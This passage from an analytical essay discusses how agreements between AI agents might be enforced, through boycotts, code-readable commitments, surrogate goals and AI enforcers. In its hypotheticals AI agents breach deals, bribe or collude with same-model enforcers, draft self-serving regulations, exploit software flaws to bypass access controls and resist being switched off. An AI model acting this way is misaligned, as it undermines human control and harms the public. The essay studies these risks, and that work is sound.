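Kolt fears that such rights could backfire. Legal recognition helped corporations become powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest, and AI agents with the same rights might do the same. In the example, A's wealth gives it more to lose but also helps it resist the enforcer. Each fall of 0.1 in the enforcer's capacity reduces the expected fine by 5, so A's stake in the courts must grow by more than 5 to offset this. Even if it does, this protects only the deal between A and B, and an agent could keep every contract while lobbying for laws that leave humans worse off.

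### Enforcement by everyone else

Agents can punish another agent without a central enforcer by refusing to deal with it. In *What Is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modelled a legal order that works this way. Buyers punish a dishonest seller by boycotting it, but a boycott needs more than one buyer, and buyers may disagree about what counts as dishonest. Law solves this by giving them a common, public way to classify the seller's conduct, so each buyer can predict when the others will join in.

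Suppose ten other agents trade with A, and each could cost A 5 by refusing to trade for a year. With the expected fine down to 10, A no longer gains from the breach if at least four of them refuse. Each loses 2 by refusing, so it will refuse only if it expects enough others to join. Without a ruling, some may believe A's claim that B broke the deal first, and the rest may then expect a boycott to fail. A court can help them coordinate by publishing a clear finding, even if it has no power over A. The diamond club's notices about unpaid awards worked in much the same way.

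Each agent would still prefer to leave the boycott to the others. The boycott is easier to sustain if agents that ignore it also lose trading partners, or if the court protects only agents that refuse to trade with outlaws. But agents might not enforce it well. In the public goods experiments, language models that could punish each other did so rarely or badly.

Agent A could also outgrow enforcement by boycott, in which other agents refuse to trade with it. To do so, it would have to stop needing the others, but it wouldn't have to defeat them. A boycott would not hurt A if it can make everything it used to buy, and the others won't join one if they can't manage without A. Copies of A might also refuse to join.

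Goldstein suggests building AI systems on a wide range of designs so that they find it harder to act together against humans. This variety would also make it harder for agents to organise a boycott, unless a court gave them a signal they could all read. Relying on courts in this way may be an advantage, since it would give humans some control over what the agents jointly punish.

### Commitments that the other agent can read

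A self-enforcing agreement needs no outside enforcer because keeping it is in each side's interest. Agents might be able to make such agreements by showing each other how they will decide. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is a simple example.

Suppose A and B each get 50 a year from the cluster if both keep the deal, and 35 if both try to grab more. If A submits Tennenholtz's program, B gets 50 by submitting the same one. If B submits anything else, A's program will try to grab more, and B can get no more than 35. B therefore has no reason to change its program, and neither does A. This doesn't depend on the fine, so the agreement would hold even if enforcement capacity were zero.

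The arrangement is fragile because a single difference between the programs ends cooperation, so two developers would have to agree on every line. Two programs that always grab are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee peace. Clifton gives an example of another gap, in which two robots each act by pressing a button. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls the hand that presses the button. With AI agents built on language models, even someone who has all of a model's numerical weights can't reliably tell from them what it will do.

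DiGiovanni's 2026 model allows more flexible programs. In his example, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50 per cent and fights if they disagree. Two agents with this program would split the resource equally, since each can see that the other won't let it take everything. But if Bob has already committed to taking 70 per cent, their demands add up to 120 per cent and they fight. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents predict each other well enough to avoid this.

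The order in which agents commit therefore matters. DiGiovanni describes how an agent that can't yet make the commitment it wants might refuse to learn about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by making a high demand early. But if both agents do this, each may lock in a high demand without knowing what the other has done.

In the cluster example, A's commitment also has to survive its upgrade. DiGiovanni mentions commitments that bind an agent's successors, and a strong enforcer could help create one before its capacity falls. While its capacity is still 0.9, the enforcer could forbid A to upgrade unless independent inspectors confirm that the new model will keep the deal. Clifton raises the related possibility that agents becoming harder to understand might want to commit while others can still check their promises. Nobody can yet guarantee that the inspectors' methods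 would work, as they would need to, on a model more capable than any they had tested.

Some commitments are meant to make a failed negotiation less harmful. Clifton describes surrogate goals, in which an agent adopts an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about. B's principal could make B treat the loss of a worthless data file as seriously as the loss of its share of the cluster. If the file is slightly easier for A to threaten, A will threaten the file. If B refuses, A deletes the file and the cluster is unharmed.

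A surrogate goal could be useful when no enforcer is strong enough to punish threats. It works only if A believes that B would give in to threats against the file about as often as to threats against the cluster. B would therefore still make concessions, and a weak enforcer would still leave it worse off. A might also suspect a trick. B could be tempted to protect the surrogate goal with another one, but each new target has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so B could end up conceding more than with a single surrogate.

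### AI enforcers and who controls them

Interveners could try to keep up by using AI systems of their own. If an AI enforcer raised capacity from 0.2 back to 0.9, A would again expect to pay 45 and would keep the deal. Kolt notes that developers have for several years used AI systems to test the safety of other AI systems, and that this approach might also be used to check whether more advanced agents obey the law. Governments could expand their use of AI in enforcement from detecting tax fraud to deciding which laws to enforce and against whom.

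Using several enforcers helps most when they fail independently. Suppose any of three AI enforcers can impose the fine, and each has a 50 per cent chance of success. If their failures are unrelated, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, and A expects to pay 43.75. If all three succeed or fail together because they share the same model's weaknesses, A expects to pay 25 and breaks the deal. Shared failures are a realistic concern, as Kolt warns that AI systems throughout the legal system may rest on just a few models. Adding enforcers also makes wrongful punishment more likely. If each wrongly punished an innocent agent 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent enforcers would do so about 14 per cent of the time.

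A might also persuade an enforcer to ignore its breach. The breach is worth 30 to A, so it could offer computing power worth up to 30 to an AI enforcer that wanted it. An enforcer built on the same model as A might ignore the breach without a bribe if it shared A's goals. The agents could also influence the rules. Kolt gives the example of an AI system that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because it wants to trade online itself. As a mild precedent, the document that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models already lists several Claude models among its authors, although Anthropic invited them to contribute.

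Whoever controls a strong AI enforcer gains power over everyone it can punish. Kolt worries that companies could direct their agents to enforce the law selectively for commercial gain, and that authoritarian governments could use agents to suppress dissent. Enforcement that caught every minor offence would also make it harder to resist an unjust law, or to challenge it in court before being punished under it. In a dispute between agents A and B, an enforcer run by B's developer would shift the deal in B's favour, as any intervener biased towards B would.

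Keeping the enforcer under human control raises the same problem as controlling A, because an AI system able to overpower A may be just as hard for humans to switch off. If humans have a capacity of only 0.2 against both, they need a reason to trust the enforcer other than their ability to punish it. Its training might provide one, but developers who could train such a capable system to be trustworthy could have trained A the same way.

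An enforcer that doesn't need to be as capable as A would avoid some of this. The owner of the cluster could install a simple program that gives each agent access to its half for one day at a time and stops renewing access for an agent that takes more. Humans would have little to fear from the program, because it has no goals and can't pursue anybody. But A might be able to bypass it if A is skilled at finding software flaws, and somebody would have to keep control of the hardware. The two satellite networks have no common owner who could install such a program. Neither government would let the other control access, and an agent that already controls its satellites doesn't need anyone's permission to move them.
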